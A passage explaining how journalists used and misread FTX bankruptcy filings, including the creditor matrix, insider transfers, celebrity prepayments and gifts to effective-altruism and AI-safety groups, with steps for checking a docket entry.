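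The estate sued over some charitable projects. In one case it accused Bankman-Fried, the foundation, its head Nicholas Beckstead and others of putting more than $71 million into life sciences companies through Latona, which it called a "sham non-profit". It alleged that the organisers hoped to profit if the companies succeeded. By May 2024 it had settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried. In a separate suit against Bankman-Fried's parents, it alleged that his father, a Stanford law professor, had directed more than $5.5 million to the university to win favour with his employer. The estate's allegations concern the people who directed the money rather than ordinary grantees.

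The lawyers decided not to pursue the smallest gifts, because recovering them would probably cost more than they were worth. Cleary does not give the cutoff, but some people who had received less than $50,000 got letters demanding repayment.

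## How did journalists use the filings?

Reporters were writing about a different kind of bankruptcy court document, a list of names, seven weeks before the debtors filed their first schedules. Their stories show how easily a court paper can seem to prove more than it does.

### The creditor list of January 2023

On 25 January 2023 the debtors filed FTX's *Verification of Creditor Matrix* (2023), a signed cover page followed by 115 pages of names and addresses. A creditor matrix is a mailing list for legal notices. Debtors have good reason to include anyone who might have a claim, because someone who never heard about the bankruptcy may later argue that its outcome doesn't bind them.

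The list gives no amounts, dates or reasons. It covers all the debtors together, so it doesn't show which company dealt with whom. One San Francisco landlord takes up 14 lines, under various spellings and addresses. Some entries, such as "Alameda - Berkeley rent" and "CARES Act deferral", look like bookkeeping labels copied in by mistake. The list also includes tax offices, the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness and the debtors' financial advisers, Alvarez & Marsal. One of the firm's managing directors signed the cover page.

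Anthropic is also listed, with an address in San Anselmo, California. The group's known dealing with Anthropic was an investment of about $500 million, not a donation or a debt owed to the company. Two British AI safety companies, Conjecture and Aligned AI, also appear, as does the Center for Emerging Risk Research, with no address. These entries don't show whether an organisation had received a grant, sold something to FTX or merely been in its address book.

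The day after the filing, *Fortune* published *FTX owes money to Apple, Google, Netflix, Yahoo, and Gisele Bündchen’s charity* (Weiss, 2023). The headline wrongly presents the debts as established, though the debtors invited the mistake by printing "Consolidated List of Creditors" at the top of every page. Weiss is more careful in the article, which opens by calling the companies "potential creditors". He points out that the lawyers gave no amounts and that some debts might be no more than unpaid subscription fees. *Fortune* added a note that the list was provisional, after the debtors warned that they might add or remove names.

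Weiss also cites an earlier filing that is much better evidence of debt. It shows $3.1 billion owed to the 50 largest unsecured creditors, including more than $200 million to each of two customers.

The Intercept's *New FTX Filing Pulls Back the Curtain* used the list to map the company's contacts in lobbying and public relations. This was a better use of the list, because a name can be a good lead even when it proves nothing. The reporters noticed Cojo Strategies, a firm owned by Corey Johnson, a former speaker of the New York City Council. No lobbying disclosure had revealed the firm's connection with FTX. Johnson did not respond to their questions.

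The article overstates the evidence when it says that the filing "listed a donation" to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The list gives only the think tank's name and address. The donation was real, but the evidence for it came from the think tank, which told The Intercept that it had received $25,000 from FTX in 2022 and returned it. The article also says that Majority Forward, a group that works to elect Democratic senators, "received cash", but cites no source beyond the list.

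It also makes too much of the nine countries and territories on the list, calling them a who's who of places with lax financial regulation. A company can owe fees or taxes wherever it is registered or does business, which would also explain why the list includes the revenue departments of Alabama and Colorado.

The Intercept disclosed at the end of the article that it had received FTX-linked money itself. Bankman-Fried's foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had paid it $500,000 in September 2022 as part of a $4 million grant, since suspended, for coverage of pandemic prevention and biosecurity. As with the think tank, the recipient's own statement is far better evidence of the gift than a line in the creditor list would be.

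### $3.2 billion for six people

On the evening of 15 March 2023, FTX's new managers announced that the group had transferred about $3.2 billion to Bankman-Fried and five colleagues in payments and loans, mostly from Alameda. Fox Business' *FTX transferred $2.2B to Sam Bankman-Fried, new management says* gives this breakdown:

| Recipient | Position | Payments and loans |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of FTX | $2.2 billion |
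| Nishad Singh | Co-founder | $587 million |
| Gary Wang | Co-founder | $246 million |
| Ryan Salame | Head of FTX's Bahamian company | $87 million |
| Sam Trabucco | Former co-head of Alameda | $25 million |
| Caroline Ellison | Former head of Alameda | $6 million |

The rows add up to $3.15 billion, so Bankman-Fried's exact figure is probably close to $2.25 billion. That figure presumably includes the $1 billion loan from Alameda that was already public in November 2022.

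The press accounts agree largely because they share a source. Fox Business quotes the estate's press release. *FTX Transferred $2.2 Billion to Bankman-Fried Via Related Entities, New Managers Say*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, attributes the figures to the same statement, as does Smith (2023) in *FTX transferred $3.2 billion to Bankman-Fried, documents show*. The agreement among the three outlets therefore doesn't independently confirm the total. Smith's headline also overstates what Bankman-Fried received by about $1 billion, because it attributes the whole sum to him. The article itself correctly says that the money went to him "and his inner circle".

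According to the press release, the $3.2 billion total excludes "political and charitable donations made directly by the FTX Debtors", more than $240 million spent on luxury property in the Bahamas, and large transfers to related companies that were not in the bankruptcy. The same set of forms covers both the donations and the $3.2 billion, so a hurried reader could easily have counted the donations in the total. Fox Business and Reuters told their readers that the donations were excluded.

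The word "directly" matters because the $3.2 billion includes Alameda's loans to executives. Some of the political gifts that prosecutors listed at the trial are therefore probably already included in that figure, and adding the two totals would likely count some money twice.

The $3.2 billion also doesn't show how much the six people kept, because the answers to question 4 leave out money that came back to the companies. FTX adds in the August notes that the answers also leave out insiders' own withdrawals, which would make the net amount larger.

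### Payments to celebrities

The Block's *FTX filing reveals payments to Shaq, Naomi Osaka, David Ortiz, and more* (2023) came out ten days after the debtors filed their amended forms in August. It reports "millions of dollars in payments" to athletes and sports organisations. The schedules list these names, but the figures beside them are not the amounts FTX paid.

The Block's figures come from question 8 of Schedule A/B, which covers prepayments. A prepayment counts as an asset because the company has yet to receive what it paid for. If FTX paid $1.2 million in advance for a year of advertising, the schedule would show only the remaining $300,000 after nine months. FTX Trading's list has $763,888.90 for the tennis player Naomi Osaka and $54,012.29 for the former baseball player David Ortiz. Both had probably received more than that, so The Block's wording, if anything, understates what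 FTX spent on them.

The Block refers to a single document without naming the debtor that filed it. This makes the story hard to check, because it also mentions the American football player Trevor Lawrence, the retailer GameStop and the investor Kevin O'Leary, and none of them appears by name among FTX Trading's $28.8 million of prepayments. Other debtors had their own lists. In a separate filing on the same day, FTX (2023) reported another $18.0 million of prepayments by West Realm Shires Services.

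The article then suggests that the estate might claw the payments back, citing a note in which the debtors warn that the amount they recover may differ from the amount listed. But a clawback undoes the original payment, while recovering a prepayment can mean getting a refund for services that were never provided. Only one line in FTX Trading's list, $4.2 million for a Formula 1 contract, is labeled "Potential Avoidance" ("avoidance" is the legal term for undoing a payment). The same list also includes $4 million held by Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's own law firm.

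### The yacht and the restored names

The August amendments also led to reports of a $2.5 million payment for a yacht for Sam Trabucco. Such an entry would normally go under Question 4, which covers transfers that benefited an insider even if the money went to someone else, such as a boat dealer. The entry is good evidence that a company paid for the yacht, but it doesn't show whether the yacht was salary, a loan or a gift. The $2.5 million may already be part of the $25 million that the estate had attributed to Trabucco in March.

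Trabucco's name was public by then, so the new information was how some of the money had been spent. For less prominent people, the names were often new too. Most individuals in the January list appear only as "name on file". FTX Trading's August list of contracts includes the names of employees and consultants beside the agreements they had signed, and omits only their addresses. A reporter could now connect a person with a particular contract or payment without a source inside the company.

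Reporters could not use the August forms to find out which customers FTX owed money, because the bankruptcy court had ruled on 15 June 2023 that the debtors could withhold customers' names for 90 days. Bloomberg, Dow Jones, the New York Times and the Financial Times had joined the case to oppose the redaction of those names, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2024), which heard their appeal.

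### Effective altruism and AI safety

Very little of the reporting on effective altruism and AI safety draws on the Statements. No news story appears to use a debtor's answer to question 9 to trace money to an organisation in either field.

Two stories from October 2023 can look like exceptions because they concern FTX court filings and name the recipients. Keely (2023) reported in *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11* that the estate had requested records from the Center for Applied Rationality, the non-profit that had received Lightcone's grants. Two days later the estate made a similar request about the Center for AI Safety, which was the source of the stories about that centre's $6.5 million.

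The other well-known cases also rest on documents other than the Statements, such as settlement papers, a lawsuit, a tax return and the recipients' own announcements. Schwartz (2023) reported $93 million of political donations in *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M* five weeks before the debtors filed any Statements, so the figure cannot have come from them.

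Reporters had sensible reasons to work from motions. A motion usually gives the recipient, the period and the total in one place, and it is news on the day the lawyers file it. Searching the debtors' incomplete lists of gifts would have taken far longer.

But a motion is one side's argument, and stories based on it can be vague about who paid. PYMNTS writes that Bankman-Fried "gave" the Center for AI Safety its $6.5 million, although the estate was asking about payments from FTX. The difference matters for clawback, and the Statement is meant to record which company paid.

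A debtor may well have listed a gift to one of these organisations without any reporter writing about it, so the lack of stories is not evidence that the Statements omit them.

### How to check a claim

The Block's report of a payment to the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal is a good test case because anyone can look up the entry.

1. **Find the debtor.** The form's own first page names it, in this case FTX Trading Ltd. The case number stamped on every page is no help, because filings by all the debtors carry the same one, 22-11068.
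2. **Find the docket number.** This is in the same stamp. FTX Trading's August schedules are number 2295 and those of West Realm Shires Services are number 2395, so a single wrong digit leads to another company.
3. **Check the version.** Numbers 865 to 1083 and 1166 are the original March forms, 1729 to 1766 the June amendments, and 1985 to 2097 the July versions with some details restored. Number 574 is the January creditor list, which is not a schedule at all. For O'Neal's entry, number 2295 is the version to cite.
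4. **Read the question.** O'Neal's entry answers question 8 of Schedule A/B, on prepayments, not one of the Statement's questions about past payments.
5. **Read the matching note.** Note 30 explains that the debtors listed prepayments at their "net unamortized value", meaning the part not yet used up. Note 48 covers payments to insiders and note 51 covers gifts.

The entry "Shaq - Signing Payment" is for $648,147.89. It supports the claim that FTX Trading still had that amount of O'Neal's signing payment on its books as an unused prepayment on 11 November 2022, but does not show how much FTX had paid him.
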